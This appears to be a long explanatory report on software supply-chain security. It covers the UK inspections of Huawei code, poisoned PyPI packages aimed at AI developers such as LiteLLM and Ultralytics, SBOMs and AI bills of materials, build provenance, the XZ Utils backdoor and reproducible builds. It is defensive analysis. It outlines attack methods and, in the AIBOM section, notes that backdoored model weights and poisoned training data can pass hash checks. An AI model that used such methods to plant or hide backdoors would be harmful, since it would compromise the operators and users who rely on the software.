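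The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". The Board already knew about the missing code when it published the report, and it knew that Huawei couldn't repeat its own builds and get a consistent binary. In 2018 the Board offered only "limited" assurance, because nobody could trace the inspected code to the programs that operators were running.

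By then, Huawei and the centre were trying to make builds repeatable for four products: a broadband system, 4G radio equipment, the core of a 4G network and optical transmission equipment. By July 2018, after a great deal of work, they had succeeded with the broadband system. The Board expected all the other products in British networks to follow by mid-2020.

A year later, no British operator had been able to install the repeatable version of the broadband system, because it depended on other software versions that didn't fit their networks. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but the centre had not finished checking them.

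The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* blamed Huawei's build process. Huawei built its software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still held source code and other files from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support and could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code. A mismatch between binaries could therefore mean that someone had tampered with the product, or only that the build had picked up an old file.

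British officials had demanded better control of code and build tools since 2010. The centre described many of the same faults in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By 2019 the Board doubted there was any point in continuing the binary equivalence programme. The centre and the NCSC wanted Huawei to redesign its build process from scratch.

Huawei then improved the process for some products, and the centre verified eight builds by the end of 2019. For those products, officials could be confident that they had inspected the code in use. They still called the work "a bespoke project" because Huawei had produced the matches specially for Britain. Telecoms equipment receives updates throughout its life, and each one could require the same effort, so the NCSC doubted that binary equivalence would last.

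Huawei promised to provide it for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* repeats this promise and again counts eight builds, but does not make clear whether they were new.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Evaluations of whole deployments | Builds matched to source | The Board's conclusion |
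|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | 1, with checks on others unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. Even if all of them had worked only on the 42 product evaluations, each product would have received less than one person-year of work. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station between them, and Huawei's patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each version separately. Huawei said the versions all belonged to one global product line, but the centre had no evidence of this and so couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

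### Flaws that could pass for backdoors

A match between source and binary shows only that the inspectors are reading the right code, and the code they read was poor. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later version had six full copies but still appeared to contain 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

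Some lines in the base station's code looked more suspicious because they redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Huawei's rules required functions that check the size of data before copying it into memory. Without that check, a program can copy too much data into a space in memory and overwrite whatever is next to it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Someone reviewing the program would see the safe name and might not realise that the check was missing. A saboteur could have used this trick, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that developers might have been hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

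In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to limit the risk. Huawei fixed the flaws but added a command that turned off other security checks, which would have been useful to an attacker. The NCSC attributed the command to a lack of security awareness and a poor repair process.

In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC attributed the defects to poor basic engineering and said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This is plausible, because there were hundreds of flaws and many were ordinary mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. But inspectors can rarely tell from code alone whether a flaw was deliberate, and the NCSC could judge only the defects they had found.

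Inspectors can sometimes get a deliberate flaw fixed without knowing it was deliberate. Suppose a product has 500 exploitable flaws, one of them deliberate, and the inspectors have an 80% chance of finding each. They would find about 400, and if the deliberate flaw was among them, Huawei would remove it by repairing everything they reported. About 100 flaws would remain, and a Chinese spy agency that knew of one could use it without planting anything.

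Repairs also took a long time and depended on Huawei. Many of its products ran another company's old operating system, in which a flaw in one program could expose everything else running on it. Mainstream support for the operating system ended in 2020. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and about a quarter still needed work at the start of 2021.

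Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The NCSC regarded this as a proposed budget for unspecified activities, and a year later it still hadn't seen a credible plan.

### Few competitors faced the same test

Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that Huawei was the only major telecoms equipment maker that let a British body test its source code, according to the South China Morning Post. He challenged Huawei's competitors to do the same. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* also called for higher industry-wide standards. The company had an obvious interest in making this case, but *The UK’s New Way on Huawei*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also suggests that Britain may have been able to scrutinise Huawei's technology more than any other supplier's.

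The Board's reports don't show whether Huawei's code was worse than that of Ericsson or Nokia, its main European competitors, because neither company underwent a similar inspection. But the NCSC judged Huawei against good industry practice and the company's own rules, and the risks it found don't depend on the quality of competitors' code. For example, in one exposed part of the 4G base station, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe versions.

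The objection is a better argument for inspecting more suppliers than for ignoring the centre's findings. Juniper sold firewalls with a dangerous random number generator for years, so being Western is a poor reason to exempt a company from inspection. Finding the staff would be difficult, since the centre already expected trouble recruiting enough engineers for Huawei alone.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

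Britain also limited where operators could use Huawei equipment. In guidance first published in January 2020, the NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep "high-risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks. It also capped these vendors' share of 5G access networks, which connect phones and other devices, at 35%. The NCSC considered Huawei high-risk partly because of its poor engineering and large market share, and partly because a 2017 Chinese law could force it to act against Britain. The cap therefore restricted vendors partly by country of origin, though the NCSC also wanted to preserve a choice of suppliers.

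American sanctions upset this arrangement. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, in May 2019. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools.

The new rule threatened the inspections. The NCSC said Huawei could no longer send the centre some of the products, designs and binaries it needed, because the centre belonged to a listed company. Huawei would also have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips or develop chip-making tools without American technology, which would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have to assess unfamiliar tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to be confident in the new equipment.

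On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributed the decision to the effect of the sanctions on Huawei's supply chain.

This explains the ban on new purchases better than the removal of existing equipment. The NCSC's analysis advised against products that Huawei would redesign because of the sanctions, but accepted the 5G equipment already in use. The government may have feared that further sanctions would stop Huawei from maintaining that equipment, a possibility the NCSC had raised. Politics may also have played a part. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative MPs. The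 political and technical reasons are hard to separate, because the American rule did obstruct the inspections.

Broadband operators received more time because they had fewer alternatives. Without Huawei, mobile operators could still buy from Ericsson and Nokia, but Nokia was the only other established supplier of fibre access equipment. The NCSC judged that relying on one company would be riskier than continuing to use Huawei for a while, so the government planned a transition of up to two years.

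To keep the centre working, Huawei transferred it on 1 November 2020 to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a new company that Huawei indirectly owned but that was not on the Entity List. The centre completed fewer evaluations that year because of the pandemic, and the NCSC expected operators to submit fewer new products in future. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to analyse, and the Board objected.

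The government has since closed the Oversight Board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. A department may supervise the remaining equipment just as carefully, but unless it publishes its findings, outsiders will no longer know how much of Huawei's software in British networks anyone has matched to its source code.

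## Poisoned packages in AI software and the software bill of materials

Anyone can read the source code of an open-source AI framework, but most developers install a ready-made package, which may not match that code. British inspectors faced a similar problem when they struggled to match Huawei's binaries to source code that few outsiders could read. At least six times since December 2022, attackers have put malicious code into packages that AI developers use. As with SolarWinds, a software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have warned anyone when the attacks happened, but it can help an operator find the affected machines afterwards.

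### Six attacks on AI developers' packages

Most AI developers write in Python and download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can upload packages. Installing one package often installs dozens of others that it depends on. The installer normally picks the newest version unless the developer specifies an exact one.

The first of the six attacks reached users of PyTorch's "nightly" builds, test versions that its developers release every day. These builds needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own download site. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer gave the PyPI package precedence, as Sophos explains. Anyone who installed a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December 2022 may have received the wrong package, according to a notice from PyTorch (2022). It collected system information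 and files and sent them to an outside server. Wiz (2022), a security company, notes that the uploader denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

Two years later an attacker targeted Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. The attacker tampered with stored files that the project's official automated release system reused, which put malicious code into two releases. The attacker then uploaded two more malicious releases directly, using an old access token that nobody had cancelled, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version stayed online for about 12 hours.

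The code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, which uses a lot of processing power. According to the site PlushCap's summary of Snyk's article, Google Colab, a service for running Python programs, was the first to notice, through its automatic abuse detection.

LiteLLM was a more valuable target. It lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface, so it often has access to the account keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two versions that stole credentials. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package caused serious problems on his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

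LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used on its own software. A criminal group had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after a previous break-in, but not all at once, so the intruders may have used an old credential to steal the new ones. The exact route into LiteLLM remains uncertain, because BoostSecurity found only a clean version of Trivy in the sample of the project's build logs it examined.

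PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM said they were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes and about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of the larger total. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations had no fixed version and took the latest.

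The largest attack by number of packages began on 11 May 2026. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, to other projects, including the AI company Mistral's official Python library. VentureBeat cites a count of 172 packages and 403 malicious versions within 48 hours.

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. In May, its staff had accidentally published the master key to an internal system. They noticed the mistake quickly but never cancelled the key, as Jensen and Wang explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). An attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to an owner of the project's code repositories, then used the token to switch off protections and point the official release system at a malicious copy of the project.

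LiteLLM's staff learned of the poisoned release a little over an hour after it appeared. The copy on PyPI was online for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The container images stayed up about 50 minutes longer, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run.

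On 17 November someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Three security companies caught them, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The toolkit still worked normally, so users had little reason to suspect it. PyPI blocked the first version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded the second, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads. An origin rule would not have stopped the attack, because these were official packages from an American company that most Western buyers would approve.

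### What an SBOM contains

In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their advice on what every SBOM should include. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 data fields, of which nine describe the SBOM itself and eight describe each component.

The table shows how an operator might record an inference server that installed LiteLLM during the March attack. The operator, the server software and the listing tool are invented.

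| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Example Bank | Identifies who made the list |
| Author signature | Example Bank's digital signature | Reveals later changes to the list |
| Format name and version | CycloneDX 1.6 | Lets other programs read the list |
| Generation context | After build | Indicates what the tool could examine |
| Timestamp | 24 March 2026, 11:20 UTC | Dates the latest update |
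| Tool name and version | ListMaker 2.1 | Helps explain errors and omissions |
| SBOM version | 1.0 | Distinguishes corrected lists |
| Component name | litellm | Names the package |
| Component version | 1.82.7 | Identifies the exact release |
| Component producer | BerriAI | Identifies who made the package |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7 | Lets a program search for the package |
| Hash value and algorithm | 64 characters, SHA-256 | Identifies the exact file |
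| Licence | MIT | States the terms of use |
| Dependency relationship | Chat server 3.2 requires litellm | Shows why the package is there |

Most organisations use one of two formats. SPDX grew out of work on software licences, and the Linux Foundation maintains it. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and was designed for security work. Both can hold the fields in the table. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with other tools, so a buyer doesn't have to choose a supplier based on the format it uses.

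The hash, licence and generation context are among the fields added since the first American guidance in 2021. Under the new guidance, authors should also mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld. Previously, a buyer might not have known which of the two a blank field meant.

This guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's coming requirement for manufacturers to draw up SBOMs.

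### Following the March attack through an SBOM

At 11:20 UTC the SBOM in the example is complete and correct. It lists a package from a real project, in a version that anyone can download from PyPI. The hash doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the operator's tool calculates it from the poisoned file, which is the same file that PyPI is distributing. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so at this point there may not be any warning to check the SBOM against.

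The list becomes useful once someone publishes an advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, identifies the affected package as "pkg:pypi/litellm" and the affected versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A program can search for those values in every SBOM the operator holds. If the operator has 3,000 servers and 12 of them contain a malicious version, the search could find all 12 in seconds.

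An operator without SBOMs would have to examine machines one by one or reconstruct what happened from logs. LiteLLM published scripts that download the logs of an organisation's automated build jobs from the day of the attack and search them for the two version numbers. This works if the logs still exist, but it doesn't cover a developer who installed the package on a laptop.

An operator who keeps only the latest SBOM can also miss affected machines. A server that installed version 1.82.7 in the morning and a clean version in the evening would look safe the next day, although the malware had already run. The operator needs the earlier SBOMs too, and CISA recommends a new one for every release or update.

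After finding the servers, the operator has to replace every password, cloud credential and database login they could reach, because the malware looked for all of these. An SBOM doesn't list which ones a server could reach, so the operator has to work that out separately. Researchers later linked an archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

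### Keeping a bad version out

A simpler control, the lock file, would have protected many victims. It records the exact package versions and hashes that developers have approved, and the installer then rejects anything else. LiteLLM's official container was safe in March because the project had fixed the versions of the packages in it. A lock file works only if the approved versions were clean, and someone must still decide when to update it.

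PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Microsoft packages, all of which were gone within a day. It would have helped less with the PyTorch attack, which lasted into a sixth day.

Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let those through. It also helps only if somebody finds the malware during those three days. McMahon discovered the March attack because he had installed the package, so if everyone had waited, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. But the Microsoft case suggests that security companies can find at least some malware without waiting for many victims.

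Large operators can keep their own collection of approved packages and install only from that. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a software company, recommends combining this with temporary build machines, credentials that expire within an hour and a block on unapproved outgoing connections. Blocking those connections, like the firewall rule in the SolarWinds case, would limit the damage even if a malicious package went unrecognised.

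Another option is to get approved packages from the supplier. LiteLLM's enterprise customers, who used a private registry, escaped the October attack. The company also plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, reasoning that attackers with AI can quickly turn a public fix into an attack. This could protect customers, but it would also give them a reason to stay with the company. Users of the public version would have to wait longer for some fixes.

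### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature can show that a package came from the official project, which an SBOM can't. It doesn't make the contents safe, since SolarWinds' signed updates contained malware. Many open-source projects now sign with Sigstore, a free public service. A developer or an automated build system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public record of what was signed and when.

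Build provenance goes further. It is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a binary. SLSA, the industry specification that describes how to create it, has three main levels for builds:

- **Level 1:** The build produces provenance, but it may be easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates each build from others and keeps the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps.

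The next table applies these checks to five of the attacks. Ultralytics has two rows because the attacker changed methods.

| Attack | Signature or provenance | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | None from PyTorch | Requiring proof that the component came from PyTorch |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Valid | A clean rebuild from the public source |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Missing | Requiring provenance |
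| LiteLLM, March | Not from the official release system | Requiring provenance, if LiteLLM had already been publishing it |
| TanStack, May | Valid | Probably none of these checks by the buyer |
| LiteLLM, October | Valid signature, but the container's build record listed the wrong source | Comparing the record with the official repository |

The Ultralytics case shows what provenance can do and how people misunderstand it. The company's chief executive said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket reports that William Woodruff, whose company had helped build the system, pointed out that the first malicious packages had valid provenance. The provenance was genuine because the official release system had built the packages.

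The records didn't stop the attack, but they helped investigators. Investigators could see from the public log that the first two versions came through the official release system, so the malicious code had to be in either the source or the build. The last two versions had no provenance. An installer that checked for it could have rejected them, but PyPI wrote at the time that tools did not yet use provenance this way.

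After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted many of the recommended controls. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists signed containers, separate repositories for testing and release, and Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build system without a permanent password. An account tied to one device in the company's office also had to approve each release.

None of this stopped the October attack. LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule that week so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes, and the attacker had stolen tokens from several of its staff. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, because one of the tokens belonged to an owner. The company had strengthened its release system but had not sufficiently protected the account that could change it.

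Customers who checked the container's signature with LiteLLM's public key would therefore have accepted the malware. But the build record listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. The official source for the release was clean, according to the article *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, so an independent rebuild from it should also have exposed the difference.

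But an attacker with an owner's account could instead have put the malicious code in the official repository. The build record would then have listed the right source, and a rebuild would have reproduced the malware. The malicious code would, however, have been visible to anyone reading the repository.

Several reports described the malicious packages in the TanStack attack as having valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were genuine but that the build platform did not meet the Level 3 isolation requirement. The attackers had taken a legitimate credential from the build machine's memory and used it to sign their packages.

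SLSA's correction matters because Level 3 is meant to keep build steps from reaching the signing secrets. It helps a buyer less, because the buyer would have seen a valid signature and needed some other way to learn that the platform was weaker than advertised. StepSecurity, which analysed the attack, said provenance "confirms which pipeline produced the artifact, not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

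### What SBOMs leave out

The March example assumed an accurate SBOM, but two tools can list different components for the same server. One might read the developer's list of required packages, which could include "litellm" without a version, and so could only record the version as unknown. Another might examine the finished server and find version 1.82.7, along with every package installed as a dependency of LiteLLM. The "generation context" field helps a buyer understand why the two SBOMs differ, but it doesn't supply the missing entries.

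Even a scan of the finished server can miss code. Developers often copy a library written in a language such as C into a larger binary, a practice called static linking. The library then has no separate file or package record that an ordinary tool could find. Specialised tools can look for recognisable pieces of it, but they may misidentify the version or miss a modified library. The company that built the binary is much better placed to list its contents.

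Incomplete software bills of materials are a particular problem in AI clusters because so much of the software is closed. A scan might list Nvidia's maths library cuBLAS as one component with one version and one hash. The hash lets a buyer check that two servers have the same file, or that a file matches a hash Nvidia has published. It doesn't show which other libraries Nvidia built into the file or whether any of them has a known flaw.

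CISA says an SBOM should cover every component, including the components of components. It wants buyers to be able to rule out a new flaw if the faulty component isn't on the list. This could be one of the most valuable uses of an SBOM, but it is safe only when the list is complete. Suppose a faulty library is on 400 servers and the operator's tools find it on 380. The operator would repair those and might consider the job finished, leaving 20 exposed.

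A buyer can ask suppliers to fill these gaps, and the rule on marking withheld information makes it clearer what to ask for. But an operator whose programs all depend on CUDA has little power to insist.

### Bills of materials for AI models

Ordinary SBOMs may also leave out the model. CISA's guidance allows them to exclude files that aren't code, and model weights are numbers rather than code. An operator could have a complete list of a server's software but no record of which model it runs.

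An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials to cover models, datasets and training details. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats can both describe these. India's cybersecurity agency includes AIBOMs in its technical guidelines. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for AIBOMs, which include models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). The elements are voluntary, and CISA said the list was not exhaustive.

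A buyer can check some of this information but must rely on the developer's statements for much of the rest. The table applies to buyers who have a copy of the weights.

| Information | What the buyer can check | What is only declared |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Their hashes, by recalculating them | That the model behaves safely |
| Software components | The installed files, with the limits of any SBOM | The contents of closed binaries |
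| Model design | The number and shape of the layers | Why the developer chose them |
| Earlier model on which it is based | Similarity between the two sets of weights, if both are available | The full history of changes |
| Training data | The data itself, if the developer supplies it | That the developer used this data and no other |
| Test results | The scores, by repeating public tests | Results from private tests |
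| Licence | The published terms | That the developer had the right to offer them |

The hash of the weights is probably the most useful entry. If an insider at the operator altered the model after delivery, the hash would change, and the server could refuse to load the model. The hash would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer calculated the hash. The operator would then have an exact record of a malicious model, much like the SBOM that correctly listed LiteLLM 1.82.7.

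Training data is harder to check. A developer could publish a clean dataset and its hash, then add a few thousand harmful examples before training. A buyer who compared the published dataset with its hash would find nothing wrong. Showing that a model was trained on a particular dataset requires evidence about the training itself.

Customers who use a closed model over the internet can check even less, because they never receive the weights. They can repeat public tests and watch for changes in the model's behaviour, but they can't calculate its hash. An AIBOM for such a service consists mostly of the provider's own statements.

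TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), a British project, proposes signing such statements. The company that supplied a dataset could sign a description of it, and the developer could sign a separate statement about the model trained on it. A buyer could then see who had vouched for each part and whether anyone had changed the statement since. A signed statement could still be false, but the signer would find it harder to deny having made it.

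## The XZ Utils backdoor and independent rebuilding of software

A signed statement about a package protects a buyer only if the signer is honest. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that most Linux systems include. One of the project's maintainers had added the backdoor and signed the affected releases. Buyers who don't want to rely on the signer can rebuild a program from its source code, but in this case the result depended on which copy of the source they used.

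### A maintainer who earned trust

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ for more than two years, and most of the work was legitimate. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), by Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, describes how Jia Tan used several online identities to complain that the project was poorly maintained. Under this pressure, the main maintainer accepted help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

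Two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained the backdoor. Most of its code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed sample files for testing the program. The instructions that unpacked those files and added them to XZ were only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that a project publishes with each version. They were a few dozen lines in a build script, with ordinary-looking comments. Anyone who read the repository would have seen some odd test files but nothing that used them.

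The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with another system component that loads XZ's library. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys, so an attacker with one particular key could run commands on the server.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his test machines were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. At first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package, but he traced the fault to XZ itself and published his findings on 29 March. By then, few distributions had included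 the new versions of XZ, and those that had included them did so mostly in pre-release systems.

The backdoor caused the delay by searching the program's memory for the functions it needed. A faster search might not have attracted Freund's attention. In version 5.6.1, Jia Tan had already changed the code in response to the memory errors and removed some recognisable names from the backdoor.

The controls in the earlier cases would have helped little. An origin rule depends on knowing who the supplier is, and Jia Tan was a pseudonym. The archive's signature was genuine, so it would have passed verification, and an SBOM would have listed XZ 5.6.0 correctly without revealing the backdoor.

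### Comparing two builds of XZ

Rebuilding XZ from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because anyone who repeated Debian's build from that archive would have run the same malicious instructions and produced the same backdoored library.

A distribution could instead compare the archive with the repository, but the two often differ for harmless reasons. Projects add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts to their archives so that users need fewer tools to build the program. Someone would have to examine every difference, and Jia Tan's changes were meant to look routine.

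Malka proposed that a distribution build XZ once from the release archive and once from the repository, then compare the binaries. If the extra files in the archive are harmless, the two binaries should be identical.

NixOS had used the archive because of a circular dependency. Building XZ from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires XZ to unpack autoconf's source code. The archive avoids this problem because it includes ready-made scripts. Malka therefore let the system build XZ from the archive as usual, then built it again from the repository once autoconf was available.

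The two builds matched for a clean version of XZ. They also matched for the backdoored version, because the backdoor was inactive on NixOS. Its build script checked whether it was running as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package build and did nothing otherwise. Malka set the variable that the script checked and repeated the builds. The library from the archive was now 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository, and it contained a function that investigators had already linked to the backdoor.

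The method worked only after Malka set a condition that he knew from other people's analysis. The result is more encouraging for Debian and Fedora, because their ordinary package builds met that condition. If they had routinely compared builds from the archive and the repository, the difference should have appeared even if nobody knew what to look for.

Jia Tan could have avoided this by putting the missing instructions in the repository too. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor and matched. But the instructions would have been in the copy of the code that other developers read, with a record of who added them and when.

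Projects can also make the archive reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project has done, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and check that nothing else is in it. Otherwise, outsiders first have to work out which version of the repository a release came from. Chinese researchers tried to do this for 2,984 Python packages, according to a monthly report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the technique. The version labels in the repositories were reliable for 85% of the packages. For the rest, the usual method would have left auditors with more than 10 million code changes to search. The researchers reduced this to under 65,000 by matching the contents of the files instead.

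### How a reproducible build works

A reproducible build takes five steps:

1. The developers fix the inputs. They record the exact source code, compiler and libraries, preferably by hash. Debian stores this information in a file with each package, so that others can recreate the conditions of the build.
2. They isolate the build. Nix, the package system behind NixOS, runs each build in a sandbox where it can use only the listed inputs.
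3. They remove accidental differences, such as the time of the build.
4. Several parties who don't depend on one another repeat the build.
5. They publish their hashes, and the user compares them with the hash of the official file.

The third step is usually the hardest. Suppose a program contains the line "built on 3 March at 10:15". Someone who rebuilds it the next day gets a different line and therefore a completely different hash, although the program works the same way. Build tools can avoid this by using a fixed date, such as the date of the last change to the source.

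Other differences come from the order in which a computer lists files, the name of the build folder, or the number of processor cores. A tool called disorderfs deliberately varies the file system's behaviour, including the order of files, so that developers can find such problems before users do. If two builds still differ, another tool, diffoscope, unpacks both and displays the parts that don't match.

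A match rules out the kind of build tampering that hit SolarWinds. But Levsen (2026) points out in *reproduce.debian.net* that insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure.

### The value of several rebuilders

Suppose a buyer accepts a binary only if three rebuilders all get the official hash, and attackers control each rebuilder with probability 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance that attackers control all three is

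0.05³ = 0.000125 = 0.0125%,

or one in 8,000. The attackers would also have to make all three report the same malicious file as the official one.

Requiring all three rebuilders to agree lets a single dishonest one block a good release. The chance that attackers control at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The buyer could accept two matching results out of three, but the chance that attackers control at least two is 0.725%, which is 58 times the 0.0125% chance that they control all three.

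The risks are not independent if the rebuilders use the same compiler. Let *c* be the probability that this compiler has a backdoor, *p* the probability that attackers control a rebuilder, and *n* the number of rebuilders. The chance that they all approve a malicious binary is then at most

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

If *c* is 1%, three rebuilders reduce the risk to about 1.01%. A hundred rebuilders would still leave it at 1%, because they would all reproduce what the compiler had inserted.

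### Backdoors in the compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how such a compiler could work in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the login program's source code and adds a backdoor when compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see this change, so the attacker makes a second one, which causes the compiler to recognise its own source code and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.

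The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the compiler's binary still carries the attack and passes it on to every later version. Building most modern compilers requires an earlier version of the same compiler, so users can't simply start again from the source.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed an answer called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the suspect one. He presented it in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. In the description that follows, *A* is the suspect compiler's binary, *S* is its source code and *T* is the second compiler.

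First, *T* compiles *S* to produce *B*. *B*'s machine code differs from *A*'s because *T* translates programs differently, but *B* should behave as *S* specifies. Next, *B* compiles *S* to produce *C*. If *A* also behaves as *S* specifies, *A* and *B* should translate any program identically, so *C* should match what *A* produces when it compiles *S*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, its output will contain the backdoor while *C* won't, and the hashes of the two outputs will differ.

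The second compiler may have other faults, provided it doesn't contain a backdoor that affects this comparison. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, which Linux distributions use widely. The method doesn't work if the compiler's output varies from run to run, and it doesn't find a backdoor that is openly present in *S*.

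Another approach is to avoid inheriting a large compiler binary. Developers of Guix, a Linux distribution similar to NixOS, begin with a 357-byte program that an expert can check by hand. That program builds a very simple assembler, which builds a more capable one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Every later step begins from readable source code. In March 2025 Malka wrote that NixOS developers were adapting the 357-byte program for their own system.

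Such a chain still runs on a processor and an operating system that the builder has to trust. The source code used along the way must also be clean. NixOS builds XZ during its own early steps, which is how the malicious archive got into the foundations of the system.

Building the same software with two different build systems can provide some of the same protection. In *Matching Hashes* (2026), the developer 0xB10C describes using Nix to build Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, and getting exactly the same file as the project's official build, which uses Guix. The match is good evidence that neither build system inserted anything on its own, but achieving it took a three-year side project.

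### How much software can people rebuild?

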